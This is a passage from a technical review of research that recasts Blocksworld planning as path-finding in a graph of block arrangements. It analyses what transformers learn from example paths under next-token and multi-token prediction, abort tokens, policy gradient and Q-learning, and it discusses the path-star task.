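3. Taking the language away separates the ability to plan from knowledge of words.
4. On a small graph that is fully known, researchers can prove theorems about what a model learns and check its weights.
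5. What they find out about path-finding therefore applies to planning.

The last of these depends on what the trained models learn and on how much the reformulation changes the problem. The other four can be assessed now.

Plans correspond exactly to paths. Each action in a valid plan is legal in the state where it happens, so it follows an edge, and the plan ends in a state that meets the goal. Conversely, any path to a goal state gives a plan, because each edge stands for an action. The only condition is that the path may end at any node that satisfies the goal. The Oregon State notes and *Discrete Planning* both include this condition, but the graph task omits it.

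The claim that many tasks are path-finding in a graph needs more care, because it depends on what the nodes are. *ALPINE* gives the example of HuggingGPT, a system in which a language model calls other AI models to carry out parts of a request. Each of those models is a node, and a sequence of calls is a path. *ALPINE* also describes a mathematical proof as a path from axioms to a theorem, and a school maths problem as a path through quantities that depend on one another.

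In these examples a node is a single item, such as a tool or a lemma, whereas in Blocksworld it is the state of the whole world. Suppose a theorem needs two lemmas, A and B, each of which follows from the axioms. A path from the axioms through A to the theorem leaves out B, so it isn't a proof. If a node is the set of everything proved so far, the proof becomes a path again: nothing, then A, then A and B, then the theorem. But the graph is no longer small, because 20 possible lemmas give over a million such sets.

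The researchers recognise part of this problem. They say that choosing tools may mean finding a subgraph instead of a path, and they leave steps with several preconditions to future work on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. They also note, correctly, that any problem with deterministic transitions becomes a path problem once its states are the nodes, but this covers only problems that meet the classical assumptions. If actions can fail at random, no fixed path is sure to reach the goal, and the planner needs a rule for choosing an action in whatever state it reaches.

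All of classical planning can be treated as path-finding in a graph, but the graphs are enormous. Tool use and proofs can be treated this way with small graphs only when each step depends on just one earlier step.

Path-finding in a graph is a good way to study planning without the help that words like "stack" give. Mystery Blocksworld has the same state graph as ordinary Blocksworld and changes only the names, yet GPT-4 solved almost none of its problems.

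However, giving each arrangement its own token removes much more information than renaming does. A Mystery Blocksworld prompt still describes states as facts about objects and lists what each action requires and changes, so a reader can apply those rules to an arrangement they have never seen. Node tokens contain no facts to which a rule could apply. Q and T both have red on blue, but the tokens don't show this, and a model can learn that they are neighbours only from paths that go from one to the other.

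Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) calls states without visible parts "atomic". It says that a problem-solving program that works with atomic states needs good rules of thumb designed for the particular domain, whereas in classical planning the description of a state can itself guide the search. A set-up with atomic states separates knowledge of one particular graph from knowledge of words, but it doesn't test the ability to reason from stated rules, which Mystery Blocksworld was meant to test.

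The clearest advantage of treating planning as path-finding is that researchers can check a trained model's weights against the graph. The adjacency matrix of the four-block graph has 73 rows and 73 columns, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Of its 5,329 entries, 240 are 1. A second matrix of the same size records which nodes can be reached from which. Because each node is one token, researchers can extract a matrix with the same rows and columns from the trained model and compare it with the true one entry by entry. No comparable check exists for GPT-4, since OpenAI has not released its weights and nobody knows what form its knowledge of Blocksworld would take.

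The simple format also makes proofs possible. Choosing the next node requires only the current node and the target, because the route so far doesn't affect which moves are legal or useful. This let Wang and colleagues derive what training does to a simplified one-layer network. Their proofs apply only to that network and format, which are very different from a large model that processes English text.

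Blocksworld is in one respect an odd choice for this purpose. Every move is reversible, so every node can reach every other, and the true reachability grid contains only 1s. Checking whether the target is reachable from a node therefore never rules that node out, though it can in many other planning domains. Kvarnström gives the example of a domain where cracking an egg leads to states from which the earlier ones can't be reached.

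### What the translation changes

The graph task and the *PlanBench* task share the same blocks and the same possible arrangements, but they differ in what the model receives and what it has to produce:

| | *PlanBench* | Graph task |
|---|---|---|
| start | a list of facts | one token |
| goal | often a few facts, which many arrangements may satisfy | one token for one arrangement |
| rules | stated in the prompt | not stated; learned from example paths |
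| answer | a list of actions | a list of arrangements |
| relocating one block | two actions | one edge |
| number of blocks | three to five in the main set | four |

Replacing actions with moves halves the length of every plan. With four blocks, the longest shortest path falls from twelve actions to six moves. In the four-action version, a state also records what the hand is holding, and Kvarnström counts 125 reachable states for four blocks. These are the 73 arrangements plus 52 states in which the hand holds one block and the other three are in one of their 13 arrangements. The smaller graph leaves out those 52 states, so a model doesn't have to track whether the hand is full.

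Naming a single target node changes the problem more, because several nodes can satisfy a planning goal. If the goal is only that orange must be on red, one can treat the two as a single glued block. The resulting three objects have 13 arrangements, so 13 of the 73 nodes satisfy the goal. Adding a second compatible "on" fact leaves three nodes, and a third leaves one. The worked example in the 2025 study doesn't show this, because its goal is a tower of all four blocks, which only one node satisfies.

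To turn the orange-on-red problem into a graph task, somebody has to pick one of the 13 goal nodes as the target. By a hand count from the start node P, one goal node (T) is two moves away, four are three moves away, five are four away and three are five away. Whoever picks T has already worked out that red can stay on blue, which is the one thing GPT-4 missed. GPT-4's plan reached V in three moves, the fewest possible from P. It used two unnecessary actions because it went to a more distant goal node than T, and the graph task cannot detect that kind of mistake because it always names the target.

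Listing nodes instead of actions loses no information in Blocksworld, because two neighbouring arrangements differ by exactly one move, and it makes the answer easier to produce. A model that lists actions has to work out where the blocks are after each one, and earlier models did this badly. GPT-4 did much better when Sel and colleagues had it restate the arrangement from time to time. In the graph task, every token of the path specifies the full arrangement, so the model gets this help at every step.

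In *ALPINE*, the model trains on 50,000 paths through the four-block graph. Those paths join 80% of all pairs of nodes, and the test uses the remaining pairs. Zhong and colleagues give the model far fewer paths but include every edge as a path of its own, so that it can learn all the legal moves. In both studies, the test problems are new but the graph is the one the model trained on. The model therefore learns one particular graph from example paths, rather than reading a set of rules and applying them.

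### Whether the problem stays as hard

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their version removes the meaning of the words "while retaining the same problem difficulty". They didn't argue that the difficulty stays the same, and in their 2024 paper they called the result of the same change from actions to nodes a simplified version of Blocksworld.

The claim is correct in one sense. Exactly the same sequences of arrangements lead from a given start to a single target arrangement, so the four-block problem is as hard as before if difficulty means the number of moves required or the number of wrong moves available.

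Finding a path in the graph is not the same work for a model as planning in Blocksworld, and most of the differences make it easier. The model no longer chooses among the states that satisfy the goal, checks preconditions or keeps track of the hand, and its answers are half as long. It could also pass the test from memory. For each node except the hub, where all the blocks are on the table, it could store one move towards the hub. It could then follow these 72 edges from the start to the hub and in reverse from the hub to the target, which connects all 5,256 ordered pairs of different nodes. Unstacking the blocks and rebuilding already made search unnecessary in ordinary Blocksworld, but here the model could use a short memorized list instead of that recipe.

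The hardness results from the theory of planning don't carry over either. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, but Helmert notes that this holds only if the problem has a compact description. The problem is then hard because the graph grows explosively as blocks are added, while the description grows slowly. Given the whole graph as a list of nodes and edges, a standard algorithm finds a shortest path in time roughly proportional to the length of the list. There is also no growth to measure here, because the number of blocks is fixed at four.

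In another respect, the graph task is harder than the original. The four PDDL action definitions apply to any number of blocks, whatever their colours. A model trained on node tokens has to learn each of the 120 edges from examples, even though many are the same move with the colours swapped. What it has learned would not help it with a fifth block, because the 501 arrangements of five blocks would all be new tokens. Ten blocks would need a vocabulary of nearly 59 million tokens, far more than any large language model has. The competition problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted had up to 477 blocks.

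The two tasks are therefore hard for different reasons. *PlanBench* requires a model to apply a few general rules accurately to arrangements that may be new to it, while the graph task requires it to store a particular network and combine pieces of it. A low score on one does not necessarily predict a low score on the other.

A planning problem can be written without everyday language and still show the blocks. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) writes an arrangement of six blocks as lists of stacks, such as [[B1, B6], [B2, B5, B4], [B3]], and at each step the model writes a move and the updated lists. The block names carry no meaning, but the lists still show which block is on top of each stack, and the model could in principle apply what it learns about one stack to another. Because an arrangement is no longer a single token, the model's weights can't be compared directly with a grid of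 edges.

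## What transformers learn when trained on paths

A model that writes a path one node at a time must choose a next node that has an edge from the current node and can reach the target. Wang and colleagues represent these conditions with the adjacency matrix A and the reachability matrix R. A(i,k) = 1 if there is an edge from node i to node k, and R(t,k) = 1 if node k can reach node t. Each node counts as able to reach itself.

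Their ideal rule starts at the source and repeats a single step. From the current node i, it picks at random any node k for which

A(i,k) = 1 and R(t,k) = 1,

and it stops when it arrives at the target t. The rule never makes an illegal move and never enters a part of the graph that is cut off from the target. If the graph has no loops, it has to arrive. If there are loops, it may wander, but it will arrive eventually.

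This rule involves no search, because R already records which nodes can reach which others. Whether a model can follow the rule therefore depends on whether training on example paths gives it a correct A and R.

### What a single layer can store

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In Theorem 2 of *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues prove that one layer with one attention head is enough to follow the ideal rule on any graph, with a chance of error as small as one likes. They build the network by hand:

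1. The attention head looks only at the second token in the sequence, which is the target t, and fetches row t of the reachability matrix.
2. The feed-forward network reads the current node i and fetches row i of the adjacency matrix.
3. The layer adds the two rows. A node scores 2 if it is a neighbour of i and can also reach t. Otherwise it scores about 1 or 0.
4. The network multiplies the scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities, so nearly all the probability goes to the nodes that scored 2.

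The network needs an embedding size (the count of numbers that represent each token) slightly larger than the number of nodes in the graph.

Theorem 2 establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Theorem 3 deals with training.

### What training puts into the weights

For Theorem 3, Wang and colleagues simplify the network further. They fix its attention on the target and reduce its knowledge to two tables of weights. W^M has an entry for each pair of current node and next node, and W^V has one for each pair of target and next node. When the current node is i and the target is t, the model gives node k the probability

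P(k | i, t) = exp(W^M(i,k) + W^V(t,k)) / Σ_ℓ exp(W^M(i,ℓ) + W^V(t,ℓ)).

The sum in the denominator runs over all nodes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula resembles the ideal rule, with W^M in place of A and W^V in place of R. A node is likely to come next if both of its weights are high.

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the node that really comes next. For W^M(i,k), the slope of the loss is the number of times the model expects k to follow i in the training paths, minus the number of times it does. Three cases follow:

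- If i is never the current node, the slope is zero and the weight stays where it started.
- If i occurs but k never follows it, the slope is always positive, so training keeps pushing the weight down.
- If k follows i at least once, the slope turns negative when the weight gets low enough, and training pushes it back up.

The entries of W^M for edges in the training paths therefore tend to become larger than the other entries, and W^M comes to resemble the adjacency matrix.

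The same argument applies to W^V(t,k), except that it depends on whether k ever appears as the next node on a training path to t. Wang and colleagues call the resulting grid observed reachability. It has a 1 for target t and node k only if a single training path to t contains k somewhere after its source. It omits reachability that can be inferred only by joining two paths. It also omits the source of each path, because the model never has to choose it as the next step.

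The theorem gives the direction in which training pushes each weight but not how far apart the weights end up. Wang and colleagues checked the result on a ten-node graph with three sets of training paths. In each case, W^V matched the reachability observed in that training set but showed none of the graph's other reachability relations.

### A worked example

In a small example, a graph has four one-way edges: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 1 to 5. The training paths are 1-2-3, 3-4 and 1-5, which together contain every edge. The model then has to find the only path from 1 to 4, which is 1-2-3-4.

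The ideal rule would look at the two neighbours of node 1, see that 2 can reach 4 and 5 cannot, and choose 2. The trained model has this to go on:

| Candidate for the next node | Follows node 1 in training, so W^M(1,k) is high | Comes after the source on a path to 4, so W^V(4,k) is high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no |

Nodes 2 and 5 have the same entries. Only one training step, from 3 to 4, has node 4 as its target. It raises W^V(4,4) and lowers W^V(4,2) and W^V(4,5), which stay equal if they start equal. W^M(1,2) and W^M(1,5) are both high because one training path supports each of them. If one ends up slightly higher, the model would have the same slight preference at node 1 for every target, so the difference doesn't help it find a path to 4.

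The model may also jump straight from 1 to 4, which is illegal. Node 4 has a high weight for this target, and a low W^M(1,4) may not be enough to cancel it.

If the graph also has a node 6 with an edge to 2, and the training paths include 6-2-3-4, then W^V(4,2) is high. At node 1, the model combines the edge from 1 to 2, which it learned from one path, with the link between 2 and 4, which it learned from another. It therefore chooses 2, even though no training path goes from 1 to 4. Adding 2-3-4 instead would not help with this choice, because 2 is the source of that path.

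A model trained this way can therefore solve some new problems, but it has no guidance when no neighbour of the current node appears after the source on any training path to the target.

Wang and colleagues grade test problems by how many steps the model must take from the source to reach a node that appears partway along a training path to the target. A problem has degree 0 if the source itself is such a node, degree 1 if the nearest one is a neighbour of the source, degree 2 if it is one step further, and so on. The original problem of getting from 1 to 4 has degree 3, and adding the path 6-2-3-4 to the training data reduces this to 1.

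### Experiments on larger graphs

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, without the simplifications, on random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Their models had one to six layers, one to six attention heads, and an embedding size of 120. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) follow the same set-up in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*. They number the nodes, add an edge from each node to each higher-numbered one with probability 0.1, and sample 20 paths for every pair of nodes in the training set. They also include every edge in the training data as a separate path.

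Accuracy was high on the smaller graphs and fell as the number of nodes grew. Extra attention heads made little difference, and extra layers helped slightly at most. Accuracy probably fell because 120 numbers per token cannot exactly represent a grid with 500 rows and columns. Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their one-layer models with an embedding size of 384 wrote a valid path on more than 90% of single attempts at every graph size they tested, including 500 nodes.

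The weights of the trained models largely matched the theory's predictions. On graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, nearly all the attention went to the target. With 100 nodes, the large entries in the part of the network corresponding to W^M were exactly the graph's edges. In the part corresponding to W^V, pairs in the observed reachability matrix had high weights, but pairs that were reachable in the graph and missing from that matrix had almost the same weights as pairs with no path between them.

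Accuracy was much lower on problems of degree 2 or more, and even six layers and six heads did not eliminate the difference. Zhong and colleagues later trained a one-layer model to predict the next node on graphs of 100 nodes. It solved about 93% of problems of degree 0, 87% of degree 1, 64% of degree 2 and 31% of degree 3.

Even with no guidance at its first step, the model can frequently succeed on these problems by guessing. The graphs have many edges, so several of a node's neighbours can often reach the target, whereas in the worked example only one could. The 64% score is therefore weak evidence that the model joins paths together, and the fall from 87% is better evidence that it doesn't.

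Wang and colleagues describe this as "a fundamental limitation" of current transformer architectures, but their evidence shows only a limitation of training a transformer to predict the next node on a fixed set of finished paths. Their Theorem 2 shows that a one-layer transformer can store the complete reachability matrix. In the worked example, raising W^V(4,2) would improve the model's answers but slightly increase its training loss, because node 2 never comes next on a training path to 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training is the problem when they suggest changing the training data or the loss. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also supports this narrower conclusion by proving that gradient training on suitably chosen worked reasoning can produce a transformer that searches a graph depth-first. With k layers, it looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is nine steps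 for six layers.

### The Blocksworld run

On the 73-node graph of four-block arrangements, Wang and colleagues trained one-layer, one-head models on 50,000 paths covering 80% of all pairs of nodes and tested them on the other 20%. They tried embedding sizes of 30, 60 and 120. The smaller models took longer to train, but all reached nearly 100% accuracy.

The weights again matched the theory. Attention concentrated on the target, and the learned adjacency matrix was almost identical to the true one. The learned reachability matrix had 24 dark columns, one for each way of stacking all four blocks in a single tower. The training paths never visit a node twice, so they can't pass through a tower. A tower therefore has no entry in the observed reachability matrix unless it is itself the target.

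These gaps do no harm in Blocksworld and may even help. Every node can reach every other, so the true reachability matrix doesn't rule out a tower as the next step. But a model that enters a tower on the way to another state has to go straight back to the state it came from. The observed matrix helps the model avoid that detour.

The near-perfect score doesn't test the limitation that Wang and colleagues found on random graphs, because no test pair had degree 2 or more. With 50,000 sequences and 73 nodes, each target has about 685 training paths on average. These paths cover so many arrangements that at least one always includes a neighbour of the source. The model had to write paths for pairs it had never seen, but it never had to infer a link missing from the training paths.

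The score also can't come from the ideal rule alone. The true reachability matrix for this graph contains only 1s, so the rule would allow every legal move and the model would choose among them at random. A random walk that starts at the one neighbour of a single tower takes 239 moves on average to reach that tower. The observed matrix would do little better, since it rules out only the towers. The trained model probably does better because its weights vary in size instead of being on or off, and are higher for nodes that appear more often on the way to a given target.

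### Predicting more than one node ahead

Zhong and colleagues trained their model with multi-token prediction. At each point on a path, it has to predict the next two nodes instead of only the next one. At test time it still writes one node at a time, using only its next-node prediction. Meta and DeepSeek have used versions of multi-token prediction in large language models.

To predict two steps ahead, the model passes its next-node scores through an additional table of weights, the transfer layer W^T:

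score₂(k′) = Σ_k score₁(k) × W^T(k,k′), where score₁(k) = W^M(i,k) + W^V(t,k).

The model gives a node k′ a high score for two steps ahead if it predicts some node k for one step ahead and W^T has a large weight from k to k′. Zhong and colleagues prove that training pushes W^T towards the adjacency matrix, which is desirable because the second step also has to follow an edge.

The second prediction helps because its errors also change the other weights. In the worked example, the graph might also have edges from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 3, with 6-7-3-4 among the training paths. At node 6, with 4 as the target, the model then has to predict that node 3 comes two steps later. The transfer layer has learned that both 7 and 2 lead to 3, so raising the score of either one makes node 3 more likely at the second step. Training therefore increases W^V(4,2) as well as W^V(4,7). The increase in W^V(4,2)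 favors 2 over 5 when the model goes from 1 to 4, even though no training path to 4 has passed through 2.

The same error also increases W^M(6,2), although there is no edge from 6 to 2. Zhong and colleagues call this spurious adjacency and consider it hard to avoid, because the model adds the two weights and the correction goes to both.

In their measurements, the benefit was much larger than the harm. They trained a simplified model on a 100-node graph and averaged its weights. In W^V, the average weight was 0.89 for pairs in the observed reachability matrix, 0.61 for reachable pairs that the model could learn only from the second prediction, and −1.21 for pairs with no path between them. In W^M, the average was 2.57 for real edges and 0.13 for the false edges that the theory predicts.

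Zhong and colleagues also improved the method in two ways. During training, they gave the transfer layer the true next node, so that a wrong first prediction would not spoil the second. They also replaced the transfer layer's single table with a small transformer. The table shows accuracy on new problems in 100-node graphs, where only 10% of reachable pairs, plus all the single edges, were in the training set:

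| What the model learns to predict | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next node only | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| two nodes, Meta's design | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
| two nodes, DeepSeek's design | 93.7% | 88.8% | 67.8% | 31.9% |
| two nodes, both improvements (six-layer transfer) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

The gains are largest on the problems that require joining paths, as the theory predicts. The transfer layer isn't used at test time, so the improved model isn't simply a bigger network. But it still fails more than half of the degree-3 problems, and predicting three nodes ahead instead of two raised its success rate on them by only a point or two. Two-node prediction also needs a large enough embedding. On graphs of 300 nodes with an embedding size of 120, the plain version of two-node prediction solved 50% of degree-2 problems,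 compared with 56% for next-node training. With an embedding size of 320, the plain version did slightly better than next-node training.

For Blocksworld, Zhong and colleagues trained on every edge plus between 100 and 500 paths of each length from two to six moves. The test set had 5,000 paths.

| Paths of each length in training | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| next node only | 45.6% | 62.7% | 70.2% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
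| two nodes, Meta's design | 42.4% | 60.4% | 68.2% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| two nodes, DeepSeek's design | 51.3% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| two nodes, both improvements (six-layer transfer) | 52.8% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 79.0% | 85.7% |

The improved version beat next-node training at every size, by three to eight points. DeepSeek's design also beat next-node training at every size, but Meta's did slightly worse than next-node training at every size, so whether predicting two nodes helps in Blocksworld depends on the design.

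The near-perfect score in *ALPINE* came from a model trained on 50,000 paths. In the first row, the same kind of model was trained on at most 2,740 paths from the same small graph and failed more than a fifth of the problems, even though those paths included every legal move.

Zhong and colleagues did not break the Blocksworld scores down by degree, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from joining paths. Some test problems may also have appeared in the training data. The graph has only 5,256 ordered pairs of different nodes, so 5,000 randomly chosen test paths will overlap heavily with the training pairs unless someone removes the duplicates, and the description of the experiment does not mention doing this.

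*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises Zhong and colleagues' analysis for being largely qualitative and for including no formal comparison with next-node training. It provides one for a different task, in which each prompt contains a new graph. The start node has two branches, and the model has to pick the one that leads to the target. Models trained to predict only the next node stayed at 50%, the score for guessing, while models trained to predict two nodes reached 100%. In a small network, Huang and colleagues traced the difference to working backwards: the model starts at the end node and then finds the node that leads to it. This is stronger evidence for multi-token prediction than the Blocksworld scores, although it concerns a model that reads a new graph instead of memorising one.

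### Flagging illegal moves and trying again

A model with gaps in its reachability matrix can also compensate by retrying, if it can detect when a guess is wrong. Feng and colleagues trained models to do this by adding faulty paths to the usual ones. Each faulty path starts correctly, makes one move that isn't an edge, and ends with a special abort token. The model learns to write the abort token but not the faulty move before it. When it aborts at test time, an outside program discards the attempt and restarts from the original prompt.

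Spotting an illegal move takes a different calculation from choosing a legal one, because the model has to compare the previous node with the current one. It can't just add a score for the previous node to a score for the current one. Suppose there are edges from a to b and from c to d, but not from a to d or from c to b. The two legal moves involve the same four nodes as the two illegal moves, so both pairs have the same total score, and no cut-off can separate legal from illegal. In the trained models, the feed-forward network made this comparison. When Feng and colleagues removed its output, the models never aborted.

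On random graphs, with an embedding size of 384, the system with the abort token returned a valid path for 98.9% to 99.7% of problems and averaged fewer than 1.1 attempts per problem. Models without the token returned a valid path for 95.0% to 98.3% of problems, even though the program also restarted them whenever a path ended at the wrong node.

Retrying would work in the example with node 5. From 5 there are no edges, so the model's next move would be illegal, and it could abort and start again. If each attempt has an independent chance π of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

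1 − (1 − π)^K.

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. The model still has not learned that 2 leads to 4, so it will have to guess again next time. Feng and colleagues tested arithmetic puzzles, mazes and random graphs, but not Blocksworld.

### Why fine-tuning copies frequencies

In their 2025 study of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues ask what a model learns if it can store any function of the current node and the target, and not just the sum of two weights. Supervised fine-tuning on example paths then has a simple best solution. Let N(i,t,k) be the number of times that k comes next in the training paths when the current node is i and the target is t, and let N(i,t) be the total over all k. The loss is lowest when

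P(k | i, t) = N(i,t,k) / N(i,t).

If seven of ten training steps from i towards t go to node a and three go to node b, the model should output a 70% of the time, whether or not a is the better route. Wang and colleagues conclude that during supervised fine-tuning the model memorises which nodes occur together.

If a combination of current node and target never occurs in training, N(i,t) is zero and every answer gives the same loss. In the more flexible model, the loss therefore neither encourages nor discourages the right answer for a new pair. This differs slightly from the argument in *ALPINE*, where the loss pushes W^V(4,2) down. The theorem shows only that a network can reach a low training loss without generalising well. Some networks may still generalise well for other reasons.

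### Policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some form of policy gradient. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the model writes a path, receives a reward of 1 if the path is valid and 0 otherwise, and becomes more likely to repeat paths that earned the reward. They prove that each round is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just written. Because the model writes its own paths instead of learning from a fixed set, it sometimes finds a valid route it was never shown, and training then reinforces that route.

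The experiment used a random graph of 100 nodes, with about 20% of the reachable pairs in the training set. All the models started from the same fine-tuned model. Accuracy on new pairs fell steadily with further supervised fine-tuning but rose with policy gradient. Policy gradient therefore generalised better from the same training pairs.

It also made the model's answers less varied. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model has stopped making mistakes, its choice among valid moves drifts further from an even spread, on average, with every round. If two routes to a target are equally good, a round doesn't change the balance between them on average, but chance shifts it one way or the other, and nothing corrects the shift. When one route has become very unlikely, the model hardly ever tries it, so training has little opportunity to make it likely again. In the experiment, the model eventually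 produced only one path for each pair, even over 100 attempts. By then its accuracy on new pairs had also begun to fall.

The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from the one it started as. This preserved variety by keeping valid moves from disappearing. It also limited accuracy on the training pairs, because it stopped the model from strongly favouring good moves to which the original model gave a low probability. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model on some new pairs and left out some old ones. Without the penalty, it learned the new pairs well but gradually forgot the old ones. A very light penalty gave the best overall result.

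### Q-learning with final and stepwise rewards

In Q-learning, a method better known from game-playing programs, the model's score for a move is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the model makes that move and then always takes the best one available. Training adjusts the score for moving to k towards the reward for that step plus the highest score available from k.

Wang and colleagues compare two ways of rewarding the model. The final reward is 1 if the model reaches the target by a valid path and 0 otherwise. The stepwise reward gives 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for every move that doesn't follow an edge.

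Training with only a final reward makes the model lose what it had learned. Steps before the target earn nothing, so the score of moving to node k depends only on what can happen after k, not on where the model came from. The score therefore can't reflect whether the move was legal. Wang and colleagues prove that if training converges, all moves that don't go directly to the target end up with the same score. In the experiment, accuracy on both training pairs and new pairs fell almost to zero.

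With stepwise rewards the scores settle at

A(i,k) + R(t,k) − 1

for any next node k other than the target. This is 1 if k is a neighbour that can reach the target, 0 if only one of the two conditions holds, and −1 if neither does. R here is the true reachability matrix, including all the links that supervised fine-tuning misses. The model can find them because value spreads backwards along edges. If 3 leads to 4, then 3 becomes valuable when 4 is the target, then 2 becomes valuable because it leads to 3, and at node 1 the model finally has a reason to prefer 2 to 5.

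All valid moves end up with the same score, so the model keeps its variety. In the experiment, the model matched policy gradient on training pairs and did clearly better on new ones. It did about as well when it learned from paths generated by the original model instead of paths it had generated itself.

These results require the model to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, including illegal moves, and to receive feedback after each step on whether the move was legal. Supervised fine-tuning provides no such feedback, so the comparison is partly between kinds of feedback, not only between training methods. In Blocksworld this feedback would be easy to provide, since a program can check whether a move is legal from its preconditions without knowing how to reach the goal.

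### What the Blocksworld comparison measured

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four-block graph, again with 50,000 paths for supervised fine-tuning. This time the training set included all pairs of nodes for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which left no new pairs for a test. They reported no accuracy for any method on this graph.

They compared how well each model had learned the adjacency matrix. Every edge appeared at least once in the training paths, yet after supervised fine-tuning the model had low weights for some edges, mostly the rarer ones. Policy gradient improved the match, and Q-learning recovered the matrix almost completely. In *ALPINE*, supervised fine-tuning alone had recovered the adjacency matrix nearly perfectly from the same number of sequences. The two studies may have sampled their paths differently, which would affect how often each edge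 appeared.

The comparison leaves out reachability, which was the main weakness of supervised fine-tuning on random graphs and the main advantage of Q-learning. On this graph there would have been little to compare, because every entry of R is 1. The formula for Q-learning therefore gives every legal move a score of 1 and every illegal move a score of 0. A model with those scores would distinguish legal moves from illegal ones but would not favour a move that leads towards the goal over one that leads away from it. The proof for the one-layer network also assumes a graph without loops, so it does not cover Blocksworld, where every move is reversible.

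## Path-finding and reachability in other tests

In *ALPINE* and the two studies that followed it, a model learned one graph of 73 Blocksworld arrangements during training and was tested only on that graph. Other researchers put a new graph in each prompt, train models on much larger graphs, or ask what is reachable in a domain described in the prompt. Models fail some of these tests even on tiny graphs, but in others they find long paths that researchers expected them to miss.

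### Stored graphs and prompted graphs

A model that learns a graph in training stores the edges in its weights, so its test prompt needs only a start and a target. When the graph is given in the prompt instead, the tester also lists the edges, usually in random order and with random node names.

Only a graph given in the prompt tests whether a model can find paths in a new world. A model can learn the answers to questions about a stored graph during training. On the four-block graph, for example, it could get from any arrangement to any other by remembering 72 moves. But if node 17 is next to node 4 in one prompt and far from it in the next, remembering where node 17 was doesn't help, so the model needs a method that works on any graph.

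A *PlanBench* problem is more like a graph given in the prompt than a stored one, although the prompt gives the rules for making edges instead of listing the edges.

Even following a single edge takes a larger or deeper transformer when the edge is given in the prompt rather than stored in the weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that, on graphs with N nodes and many edges, a single attention layer needs a size that grows as N² to find the next node. Size means the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision. With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough. Each edge appears in the prompt as three tokens: the source, the target and a marker that shows they form an edge. The first layer copies the source's name to the target's position. The second finds the position where the copied name matches the current node and reads the target there.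 One layer was enough in *ALPINE* because the weights already contained the adjacency matrix.

Language models did poorly in early tests that described graphs in the prompt. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues tested them with CogEval, a set of tasks that included path-finding problems written in ordinary language. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites the failures from that study in describing a growing suspicion that models trained to predict the next token are bad at planning.

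### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to test whether the training method itself causes such failures. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a start node in the centre and several separate arms of equal length. The prompt lists the edges, all pointing outwards, and names the node at the end of one arm as the goal. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

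For example, the edges might be 3 to 9, 7 to 5, 5 to 2 and 7 to 3, with 7 as the start and 2 as the goal. The problem is easy to solve backwards, because only node 5 leads to 2 and only node 7 leads to 5. But the model writes forwards, so it has to choose between 3 and 5 before it writes anything else.

Standard training makes this choice hard to learn. When the model practises predicting a token, it sees the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. This has three effects:

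1. To predict 2, the model sees that the path so far is 7, 5. It can find the edge that starts at 5 and copy the other end, without looking at the goal.
2. The same shortcut gives every node after the first choice. The model learns it quickly, and those nodes then teach it nothing more.
3. Only the first choice is left to teach the model to look ahead. The training signal depends on whether that one node is right, so a model that has learned to trace part of the route back from the goal gets no credit for it.

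Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning the first choice alone could take exponentially long. If tracing the route takes ℓ operations and the model has C candidates for each, there are C^ℓ combinations, and nearly all of them give equally bad results.

They trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 examples each. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

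Further tests support the explanation. When the researchers started the answer on a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, accuracy rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. They also hid the correct earlier tokens during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn even the training examples.

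In the path-star task the model's first prediction is already a guess, so the failure differs from the gradual build-up of small errors over a long answer. If a checker rejected wrong answers, a model that guesses among five arms and then follows its guess accurately would need about five attempts on average to find the right path. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no program wrapped around the model could recover a plan from it is therefore too strong.

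The task has prompted several follow-up studies. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) discusses the conjecture that the same problem limits next-token training on more complex planning tasks. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that a standard language model can represent a solution, but calls it an open question whether teacher forcing can teach the model one. Changing what the model predicts can help. Multi-token prediction succeeded on the two-branch graphs described in the previous section, which were much like path-star graphs with two arms.

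### Training a small model to search

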